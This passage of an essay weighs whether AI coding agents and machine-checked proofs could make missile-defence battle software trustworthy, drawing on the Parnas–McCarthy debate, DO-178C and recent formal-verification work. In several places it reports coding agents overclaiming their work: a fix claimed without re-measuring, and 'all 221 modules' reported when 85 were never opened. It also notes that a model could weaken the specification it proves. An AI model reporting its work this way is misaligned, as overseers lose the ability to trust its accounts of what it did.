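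Both figures show that agents do useful work on real programs, but neither measures reliability in a safety-critical system. The 90 percent figure measures who wrote the code, not how many errors it contains, and Anthropic can repair most of its software after releasing it. Open-source maintainers can also accept a change knowing that users will report errors that reviewers missed. The FrontierCode tasks are hard, and a change can lose marks for bad style as well as for errors, so the score does not mean that half of all AI-written code is defective.

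Even a perfect score on FrontierCode 1.1 would be weak evidence that a model was reliable enough for SDI. The benchmark's main set has 100 tasks, and a model that failed 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048). To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers would need it to pass about 3,000 tasks without a failure, randomly sampled from the work it would actually do. Battle management software would involve many thousands of such tasks, and any of them could introduce a fatal error.

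### Studies of safety-critical code

Researchers have tested language models on code for cars, drones and industrial controllers, but the models were often out of date by the time the results appeared.

Some of the 2025 results were poor. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel and Zolfaghari (2025) gave models an automotive programming task with three levels of help, ranging from a one-line request to a prompt that included a list of vehicle signals and a skeleton of the program. The models often broke the rules of the programming language or referred to things that did not exist. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced a correct program, and only with the most help. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) checked C++ code against MISRA, a set of rules for critical systems that restricts error-prone coding practices. None of the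 popular models he tested produced compliant code by default.

Models do better when tools check the code and return the errors. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) tested this on 5,000 C programming tasks relevant to embedded systems. For CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, the rate of security defects fell from 49 to 19 percent when the model could revise its work using error reports and examples of earlier repairs. In *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026), AI wrote drone missions. On average, 44 percent of runs succeeded with a tool that checked only the code, and 56 percent with one that checked only the flight path. With the full set of checks, 88 percent succeeded, because the tools caught different failures.

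Newer models are much better at small control programs. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' main test, the agents had to rely on their own tests and could submit only once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, GPT-5.4 mini passed 8, and the smallest model passed none. Some tasks were considerably harder than the pump task. One program had to keep a pressure vessel venting until both the pressure sensor and the door sensor had given valid readings. Another had to filter, settle and drain a tank in the right order, and start again if the water turned cloudy. OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.4.

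GPT-5.4's pass rate comes from only fifteen runs on five tasks, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 70 to 99 percent. The researchers also made sure that every hidden test matched a requirement in the written request. This is a fair way to compare programmers, but it leaves out the difficulty of specifying what an enemy will do.

Agents that write their own tests can also spend their effort on the wrong faults. *DualGauge* (2025) reports an audit of 30 failed cases from coding agents. The agents had repaired servers that would not start and added missing software libraries, but left the functional and security defects in place because their tests did not cover them.

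The study closest to industrial practice comes from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had models write 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production, and counted how often each version broke coding rules. In C, the engineers' code averaged 2.45 violations per function and the best model's averaged 1.22.

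Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that this apparent advantage for AI mainly reflects how their checker works. The checker searches the text for familiar patterns. For example, it flags a function that uses data without first confirming that the data exists. The models routinely added such checks. The engineers often left them out because another part of the program had already made the check, which the checker could not detect. In C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers' code broke 0.84 rules per function, fewer than the best model's 1.25.

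Unnecessary checks take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long a program will take to run. In software with absolute deadlines, a model could therefore improve its score while making the program worse. The study also did not measure whether the functions compiled or met their requirements.

Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time.

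The programs in these studies are tiny compared with battle management software. *When Agents Implement Systems* (2026) describes a larger job, though not a safety-critical one, in which Claude built a data system with several interacting parts from a detailed specification. Claude introduced five known defects, and there may be others that nobody noticed. It later diagnosed and fixed the five, sometimes only after the user reported a symptom. It also claimed one fix without repeating the measurement that would have shown whether the fix worked.

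### Supporters and sceptics

The US military is among those optimistic about AI-assisted development. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (as the Pentagon now calls itself), took effect in September. It describes such development as "a significant force multiplier for the delivery of speed and quality". The department wants teams to "confidently adopt AI in mission-critical software development contexts". In February, officials had asked companies for AI coding tools that could serve developers across the department. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*, they said the lack of such tools was slowing the delivery of mission-critical software.

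Some engineers who work on high-assurance software are more cautious. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues report progress at Collins Aerospace in adding OpenAI's Codex agents to a DARPA toolset for critical software. But they write that invented facts, running costs and a shortage of specialised data still hinder the use of language models in safety-critical work.

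*Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone control station that AI wrote, and calls the testing of AI-generated code "an open problem". In that project, a person with a separate radio transmitter could always take over the drone, but a missile defense would have no equivalent.

### What DO-178C demands

Aviation authorities judge the software aboard civil aircraft by a standard called DO-178C. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software that met the standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that correctly implemented flawed requirements repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor.

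DO-178C is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm, and its strictest level, Level A, covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. In an example from Zinovyeva and colleagues, a requirement limits engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 revolutions a minute, and a comment above the function that checks the speed cites the requirement's number. An AI agent can add such references quickly, but someone still has to confirm that they are right.

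Engineers must also show that tests based on the requirements exercise the code thoroughly, which the standard calls structural coverage. The earlier loop for finding the nearest target accepts a target *t* when this condition is true:

```
t is unassigned and (best is none or t is nearer than best)
```

At level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single unassigned target is enough. At level B, they must also make the whole condition both true and false, so the engineers add a target that already has a weapon. At level A, they must show that each of the three parts can change the result by itself.

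Suppose the loop examines a target at 300 kilometres that already has a weapon assigned to it, then unassigned targets at 700, 900 and 400. It rejects the first because it is assigned, accepts the one at 700 because it has no best target yet, rejects the one at 900 because it is farther away, and accepts the one at 400 because it is nearer. This list achieves full coverage at level A, and the loop correctly returns the target at 400. The test would give the same result if that target were a decoy.

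Test coverage is still useful for AI-written code because it shows which code the tests never reach. If an agent adds a check for something that cannot happen, engineers have to justify the check or remove it.

DO-178C also has rules for tools. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a code generator can put errors into the aircraft's software. Engineers who want to rely on its output without fully checking it must first qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the job.

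Qualifying a code generator is realistic if the generator is simple. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes one that fills in templates to produce the code that carries data between a drone's systems. Its developers hope to qualify it for software up to level C. They can test each template, and the same input should always produce the same code.

A language model accepts almost any request, may answer the same request differently each time, and may be out of date within months. An older edition of NASA's software handbook advises projects to verify every version of a code generator they use and to control its inputs. A project using a coding agent would have to repeat this verification whenever the supplier changed the model.

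Certification is also slow. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-checking tool, reports that developers working at level A produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at a cost of about $100 a line. At those rates, and with 250 working days a year, the 10 million lines that the Fletcher panel expected for SDI would take between 3,300 and 13,300 person-years and cost about $1 billion, which SDI could have afforded. Typing 12 lines takes only a small part of a day, so most of the time must go into requirements, reviews, tests and records. A machine that only wrote code faster would therefore save little time. An agent could also draft the tests and records, but if it had misread a requirement, its tests might contain the same mistake as its code.

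### What the authorities say about AI-written code

Authorities in aviation and defense allow engineers to use AI tools but want evidence that does not depend on trusting the AI. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of regulators in September that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If engineers rely on the output without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

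Under this approach, an agent could write flight software that people then verified in the usual way. People could also verify battle management code this way, but not its assumptions about the enemy's decoys.

Despite its praise for AI, the Department of War's instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and the code must go through reviews and security tests similar to those for handwritten code. Projects must also record which models and versions they used. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

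NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. It states that "no provable means yet exists" to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles. This guidance mostly covers AI that makes decisions inside a working system, so it applies more directly to AI running the battle than to ordinary code that an AI wrote beforehand.

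The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also focused on methods for assuring the safety of AI. The Air Current, an aviation news site, described the agency's 2024 plan as incremental and said the FAA had long ago ceded leadership on AI to EASA.

Standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. ELISA (2026), a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products, listed ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard on AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

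### Whether AI-written code is harder to understand

Expert systems and neural networks are hard to understand, and they would have run the battle themselves. A language model is even harder to understand than most expert systems, but it can write ordinary code that engineers can read and test, and that stays the same until someone changes it.

Small pieces of AI-written code may be easier to follow than human code. The extra checks that Zinovyeva and colleagues found let a reader see what a function assumes without searching the rest of the program. AUMOVIO's engineers relied on checks elsewhere. This is efficient, but it creates the kind of hidden dependency that Green and colleagues blamed in 1983 for the high cost of maintenance.

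The greater danger is that nobody will know the program well. When people write a program by hand, someone has to think through each part of it, but when an agent writes it, perhaps nobody does. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that an AI developer "cannot be asked to explain its decisions post-hoc". Engineers can still ask the model, but it may give a plausible reason unrelated to how it wrote the code. An expert system could at least list the rules it had used. Human programmers can be unreliable sources too, since they forget their reasons, leave their jobs and often write little down.

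The amount of code makes this worse. Assuming a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, 10 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about three months for a hundred people. A national defense programme could afford that, but each reviewer would see only one percent of the program, and many of the worst errors come from the way distant parts interact. Engineers' reading speed also does not rise with their output, so those who produce 45 times as much code as before have to review it less carefully, hire many more reviewers, or leave much of the reviewing to AI.

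Good documentation would help, and AI can write it cheaply. According to *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a paper on medical software, existing AI tools often produce superficial summaries and overlook the overall design. In the study, eight language models wrote documentation and four others graded it. Grades from language models are weak evidence that the documentation would help a doctor or an engineer understand the software.

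Documentation can also mislead readers without containing a false statement. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reviewing payment software reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four defects researchers had planted. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which examined 547 real failures of coding agents, found a tendency to put the appearance of success ahead of doing the job correctly. Because the study covered only failures, it does not show how common this tendency is. Still, the finding is a reason to check an agent's account of its work against the work itself.

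The best answer to the worry about opacity is probably that agents can rewrite code with little effort. People put up with tangled programs because replacing them costs too much. An agent can reorganise a program, remove duplicated code, or try several designs so that engineers can keep the simplest. DEC had to design a new language to organise R1's thousands of rules, a job that an agent might have made much easier.

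A rewritten program needs new reviews and tests. If agents rewrote a tenth of a 10-million-line program every month, reading the changes at 200 lines an hour would take about 30 people working full time, and they would also have to check how the new code affected the other nine million lines. SDI's weapons and sensors would have kept changing for years, so some of this work would have been unavoidable. A team that used agents to keep the program small and simple could understand it better than a team that wrote everything by hand, if it used much of the time it saved to read the code.

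## Machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification

Engineers could skip much of that reading if they had a proof that the code met its specification on every input. Language models can now write such proofs, some millions of lines long. In 1985 Parnas gave several reasons why proof could not make SDI's software reliable. Most of them concerned the proof techniques of the time, which have since improved greatly.

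### Proving a short program

A specification for a short program usually consists of a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. A proof shows that whenever the precondition holds, running the program makes the postcondition true.

Suppose a defense needs a function that assigns interceptors to targets and never uses the same interceptor twice. The precondition is that the list of available interceptors has no repeats. The postcondition is that no interceptor appears more than once in the finished plan. An engineer writes this:

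```
assign(targets, interceptors):
    free = copy of interceptors
    plan = empty list
    for each target t in targets:
        if free is not empty:
            i = first interceptor in free
            remove i from free
            add (t, i) to plan
    return plan
```

The lists can be any length, so nobody can check the cases one at a time. The engineer instead looks for a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. This one has three parts:

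- `free` has no repeats;
- no interceptor in `plan` is still in `free`;
- no interceptor appears twice in `plan`.

At the start, `plan` is empty, so nothing in it can be repeated or still in `free`, and `free` has no repeats because of the precondition. Suppose the invariant is true before a pass in which the function picks interceptor 7. Since 7 was in `free`, it was not yet in `plan`, so adding it creates no repeat there. `free` held only one copy of 7, so after the removal nothing in `plan` is still in `free`. Removing an item from `free` cannot create a repeat there, so the whole invariant is still true after the pass. If `free` is empty, the pass changes nothing. The loop makes one pass for each target and then stops, with no interceptor appearing twice in `plan`.

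This argument covers any number of targets in any order, which no amount of testing could do. But it proves only what the postcondition states, and a function that always returned an empty plan would meet the same specification. A careful engineer would therefore also require the plan to cover every target or use every interceptor, a requirement this function meets. The function could still assign an interceptor to a decoy or to a target too far away for it to reach.

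The proof also depends on the precondition. If two satellites report interceptor 7 and it gets onto the list twice, the function may assign it to two targets. To rule this out, someone has to prove that the code building the list removes duplicates. Large proofs grow this way, with the postcondition of one piece of code supplying the precondition of the next.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

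People make mistakes in arguments like this one, so engineers write the arguments in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean and Rocq are widely used systems for this. Each has a small core, called the proof checker or kernel, which checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic.

One step in the example goes from "nothing in `free` is in `plan`" and "7 is in `free`" to "7 is not in `plan`". The checker confirms that the proof has already established the first two statements and that the step fits a rule for applying a general statement to a particular case. It needs no information about what an interceptor is. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof.

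Finding a proof may take ingenuity, especially in choosing the invariant, but checking it takes none. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 89 by 97. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The reader does not have to trust the model's account of its own work, which is a great advantage over most AI-written code.

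Someone still has to make sure that the model has proved the right statement. A model could weaken the postcondition, or add a false assumption from which anything follows. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind system of the same name guards against this by separating specification from proof. An agent writes the specification under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

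The software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying blue check marks beside a very short "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The "proof" exploited a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and has since been corrected. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but someone who looked only at the check marks would have accepted an invalid proof. A project with lives at stake could run its finished proofs through a second checker written by other people, which is practical because checkers are small.

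### What McCarthy and Parnas disagreed about

John McCarthy, who had originated some of the main methods of program proof, argued over about seven weeks in 1985 that they could help SDI. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy 1985), a file of drafts from late July, he wrote that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs, though the work might take great effort and a long time. He thought mathematical methods were especially important because the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the enemy's weapons. Engineers would write a simulated environment and use it both for ordinary debugging and as part of the proof, which would show how the battle management program behaved when it interacted with that environment.

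McCarthy (1985) wrote to members of Congress on 31 July that mathematicians could already prove parts of a program correct and have a computer check the proofs. He also cited AT&T's telephone-switching software as a large program that had worked from the start.

The journal *Science* quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston as seeing no valid prospect, in the foreseeable future, of writing 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy (1985), in *Statement on SDI*, replied that no principle of computer science ruled out writing that many correct lines, or any other number. A week later he complained on a Stanford bulletin board that SDI's critics were claiming an authority they did not have, though he admitted he was not familiar with the literature on software engineering.

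Parnas answered on 15 August in messages published in *RISKS-1.2* (1985), an issue of the RISKS Forum newsletter, which Neumann edited. He said he had never argued that any program could not be written and debugged, only the "much weaker and safer position" that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged". Besides the doubt about the specification, he pointed to the size of the smallest mathematical description of what a program does. A short formula can describe how a beam bends under any load, but a program with thousands of branches may have no complete description much shorter than itself, which leaves an enormous amount to check.

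Parnas was understating what he had published. He had written in his essays that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that a convincing proof of even a small portion of it was "inconceivable" to him. So McCarthy was right that the critics were claiming more than uncertainty.

Peter Karp tried to narrow the dispute on the same bulletin board. He wrote that people could not use existing theory to prove such complex programs correct, but that the theory did not show such proofs were impossible. The remaining question was how likely current methods were to produce software reliable enough for the purpose, and Karp thought computer professionals were among the best people to judge that. McCarthy did not address this argument in his next message. He instead wondered whether the critics hoped SDI would fail, and suspected them of partisanship.

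McCarthy (1985) gave his fullest answer on 12 September, in *Statement on SDI for RISKS*. He wrote that if the physics allowed a good defense, "the programs can be written and verified", though he thought this would be quite difficult. He expected computer-checked proofs to play some role, along with efforts to anticipate the most serious bugs and to have many people review the critical parts.

In the same statement, McCarthy granted that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it. This was close to Parnas's argument, but McCarthy found it reassuring. He was replying to the fear that the Soviet Union would attack at the first sign that the United States was deploying a defense, and he thought doubt about how well it worked would make Soviet leaders wait. John Shore, by contrast, wrote in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.10* (1985) that because nobody could establish that SDI worked,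 it was absurd to offer to dismantle America's missiles in exchange for it.

McCarthy and Parnas judged the software for different purposes. McCarthy valued even partial protection and thought an imperfect defense could deter an attack. For that purpose, a program with proofs of its critical parts and a good record in simulation might be enough. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which requires a country to stake its survival on the program.

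They also disagreed about how much a simulated war could show, since McCarthy's method would prove only that the program behaved correctly in the simulation. Better proof techniques make it easier to handle a large description, because a computer can check far more than a person can read, but they do not help anyone find out what the attacker will do.

### The size of the program

Parnas wrote that the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. SDI's software would be several orders of magnitude larger than anything automatic provers could handle.

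For years the best-known achievement in the field was the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. seL4 was more than 17 times the size of the programs Parnas had in mind, but the method required far too much work to be used for SDI. At the same rates, the Fletcher panel's 10 million lines would have required about 23,000 person-years and 230 million lines of proof.

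AI has greatly reduced the labour of such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a program-proof company. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the system turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

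Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq proof, or some 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. While trying to prove that the programs were safe, it found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed and prepared corrections. One of the errors was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

One project produced nearly as many lines of proof as the SDI battle management program would have needed at seL4's ratio of proof to code. Parnas's objection that nobody can write proofs on this scale no longer holds.

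The comparison has limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, not everything the libraries can do. They establish that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Battle management software could pass the same test even if it labelled every object a decoy. The seL4 proof was more demanding because it showed that the kernel's code met its specification. Claude has also produced some proofs of that kind, including one that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard.

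The libraries are also separate programs, whereas the parts of a battle manager depend on one another. Horning's warning that every tenfold increase in size brings new problems could apply to proofs too. Precise preconditions and postconditions reduce this risk, because an engineer who uses the `assign` function needs to know only its specification. But when that specification changes, every proof that relied on it may need repair, and SDI's weapons and sensors would have kept changing for years. Repairing the proofs would have been ruinously expensive at seL4's prices, but it is much more manageable if agents can redo them overnight.

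Parnas also doubted that anyone could prove much about programs such as a model of the Earth's gravity field. Such programs were larger than those in the proofs he had seen, had less tidy specifications, and were often written in languages whose exact meaning was hard to define. Engineers can now avoid the language problem by proving properties of the compiled machine code, as Anthropic did. The specification for a gravity program can be a formula and a permitted rounding error, and a proof can show that the program computes the formula within that error. The proof cannot show that the formula describes the Earth accurately, but physicists can check that with satellites.

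### Proofs that nobody reads

Parnas pointed out that many published proofs contained errors, even in pure mathematics. He trusted proofs that were small, well polished and carefully read. A proof of any portion of SDI's software would be long and complex, and only its author would read it.

Richard Lipton, a member of the panel Parnas left, had made a similar argument in 1979 with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, discussing and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the present enthusiasm for program proof mainly to AI coding. AI makes proofs easier to write, and it leaves engineers with programs they do not fully understand, so they need some other reason to trust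 those programs.

A recent result in mathematics is an extreme test case for the argument about unread proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour full time would need more than a century to finish it.

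The agents' work confirmed Parnas's suspicion of long human proofs by exposing problems in published arguments that experts had built on for decades. Most of the problems were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom listed 34 as noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way.

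But in the same work, Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the new proof, so nobody has to read 43 million lines to believe it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. People had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof.

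People still have to read the statement of what has been proved. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is one line that a schoolchild can follow, but for software it is longer. AlphaProof Code proved security properties of the software library behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, while the proofs would take 32,500 hours.

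That is an excellent trade-off for Signal, because cryptographers can state exactly what secrecy means. A specification for battle management would probably be much longer than 26,000 lines, and its readers would have less basis for judging whether it was right.

### Several computers at once

Parnas wrote that the most practical proof techniques worked only for sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. Battle management software would run on many computers at once, and the order in which they acted would depend on unpredictable events.

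The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two programs that take ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. A fault may appear in just one of these orders, and testers can try only a few.

The proof of the `assign` function covers only one computer. If two battle stations each have a list of the same interceptors and run the function at the same moment, both may assign interceptor 7. Together they would then break the rule that was proved, even though each station ran a program with a valid proof.

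One remedy is to have five computers keep records of which interceptors are in use. A station may use interceptor 7 only after at least three of the computers have recorded the assignment, and no computer records a second assignment of the same interceptor. Any two groups of three chosen from the five share at least one computer, so two stations cannot both get the three records they need for interceptor 7. This is true whatever order events happen in, so the proof does not have to list the possible orders.

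Engineers have proved that real systems of this kind meet their specifications. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft completed IronFleet, which included a working program for keeping copies of a service on several computers. They proved that the copies would behave like a single reliable machine even if the network lost, delayed, duplicated or reordered messages and some computers stopped. This result was much stronger than the protocol proofs Parnas knew about, because it covered the running program as well as the rules for exchanging messages.

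AI has made less visible progress on verifying concurrent programs than on verifying large ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude turn a program into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections for ordinary bugs and for race conditions, faults that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus thought this was an excellent way to find errors but not a proof that the program was correct. Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries did not cover problems caused by several threads running at once. Concurrent code remains harder to verify than sequential code, though concurrency is no longer a reason to think proof impossible.

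The loosely connected defense that the Eastport Study Group wanted would have been easier to prove correct. If designers divide the interceptors among the stations in advance, two stations can never select the same one, and they do not need to exchange messages to prevent it. However, one station may run out of interceptors while another has some to spare.

### Equipment that fails in unknown ways

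In 20 years of watching people try to prove programs correct, Parnas had seen only one attempt to show that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that attempt relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. He knew of no technique for dealing with unknown failures or errors in the input data.

Having five record-keeping computers partly overcomes this objection. If any two stop, at any moment and for any reason, the other three can continue, so engineers do not need to predict which two will fail. They can also allow for damaged computers that send false messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that a group can still reach agreement if fewer than a third of its members do this, so seven computers could tolerate two such failures.

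Such proofs assume a limit on the number of failures instead of listing the possible ones. Engineers can estimate a reasonable limit when parts wear out independently, but an attacker would try to exceed it. If three of the five computers stop, the remaining two can no longer approve assignments, and the system stops defending anything. It still satisfies the postcondition, because no interceptor is used twice.

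In September 1985, Martin Moore calculated how quickly a limit like this could fail, also in the RISKS Forum newsletter. Moore had written most of the central software for destroying errant missiles at Cape Canaveral, and he was more optimistic about SDI's software than Parnas was. He considered a defense with 100 platforms in which one has already failed. If whatever disabled it has a 50 percent chance of disabling each of the others, the probability that at least 50 platforms respond correctly is about 50 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, that probability falls to about 2 percent. Moore wrote that he had no idea how likely such linked failures were, since they might come from unknown design faults or unknown hostile actions.

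Errors in the input data are easier to deal with now. Anthropic's proofs cover every input up to the size limit, including garbage, so a damaged sensor that sent nonsense could not crash a program with such a proof. If a sensor reported a believable but wrong position, however, the program would process the reading correctly and still send an interceptor to the wrong place.

### Programs written together with their proofs

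Engineers can also ask AI to write a new program and its proof together. This can be easier than proving an existing program correct, because the AI can choose a design that suits the proof.

Until recently, people had to do much of the work of proving programs correct. Some languages, such as Dafny, use automatic solvers to find many of the proof steps. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that users often had to supply hints such as loop invariants, which most programmers had never learned to write. The Dafny project built a tool that used language models to add these hints. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found an early version of Claude Code surprisingly good at proofs, but still had to act as its "project manager".

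Vericoding, a benchmark from September 2025, asked language models to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the author must write more of the proof. These figures are now less useful as a guide to current ability than as a baseline, because AI has since completed whole programs far larger than a typical benchmark task.

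One of them is lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built it and proved it correct on their own. Compression suits this approach because part of its specification is unusually clear: decompressing a compressed file must give back the original.

In the project with Theorem, AI also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof in Verus that it followed a formal specification of Python's behavior. The proof did not show that the specification matched real Python, so the developers tested this by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and that the remaining differences were known special cases.

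The system in Theorem's *lf-lean* translated material from Rocq into Lean and verified the translation, about 350 times faster than people could have done by hand. People defined once what counted as a correct translation, and the system derived the specification for each task from that definition. This approach needs an original to compare with, such as CPython or the Rocq files. SDI had no earlier missile defense whose behaviour a new program could be required to match.

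### What the proofs leave out

Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs. For battle management, the most important gaps in verification concern the compiler, the hardware, timing and the physical world.

The compiler is the easiest of these to deal with. It translates source code into machine instructions, and an error in it could break a program whose source code had been proved correct. One solution is to prove the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof that dates from 2005. The other solution is to prove properties of the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic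 and Google DeepMind both did this. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, extended the approach to a complete Linux program for x86 processors. These are harder to describe mathematically than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's work, but far more common.

A proof about machine code depends on a description of the processor, and a real chip may not match it. Some proofs also depend on a copy of the software. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the evidence that the copies match the real program comes only from tests, on tens of thousands of inputs for each function.

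In a nuclear war, the hardware might stop matching its description partway through the battle. When Horning visited the SDIO panel in 1985, someone remarked that no effective shield existed against the fast neutrons from a nuclear explosion. Radiation can change a bit in a computer's memory. In binary, 7 is 111 and 5 is 101, so one changed bit could turn interceptor 7 into interceptor 5 on the list of free interceptors. If interceptor 5 was already in use, `assign` would use it twice, despite the proof. Memory that detects and corrects such errors reduces the risk. Engineers can include this memory in a proof, but the proof would again hold only up to some number of errors.

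Timing is a larger gap, because Anthropic's proofs show that a program finishes, but not that it finishes within a tenth of a second. An engineer could prove that `assign` makes one pass through its loop for each target, and then calculate the largest number of instructions it would need for 100,000 targets. Converting that count into seconds is harder, because a modern processor's speed depends on what is already in its fast memory and what else it is doing. Designers can choose simpler processors with more predictable timing, but the guarantee would still apply only up to 100,000 targets, and the attacker decides how many objects to launch.

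Proof offers the least protection against errors in the physical model. An engineer can prove that a program solves the equations for an object in free fall to within a metre, for every starting position and speed, and a checker could confirm the proof in minutes. But if the attacker fitted a warhead with a small rocket that fired during the midcourse phase, the equations would no longer describe its path, and the interceptor would miss even though the program met its specification.

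## Whether AI can supply the missing specification

Parnas's strongest argument would hold even if machines wrote perfect programs and perfect proofs:

1. People can trust battle management software only if they can judge it, before a war, against a specification they have good reason to believe.
2. That specification has to describe the enemy's missiles, warheads and decoys.
3. Nobody can know these for certain before the battle, and the enemy can change some of them on the day.
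4. Automatic programming and proof can only make a program match its specification.
5. Therefore neither can make the software trustworthy.

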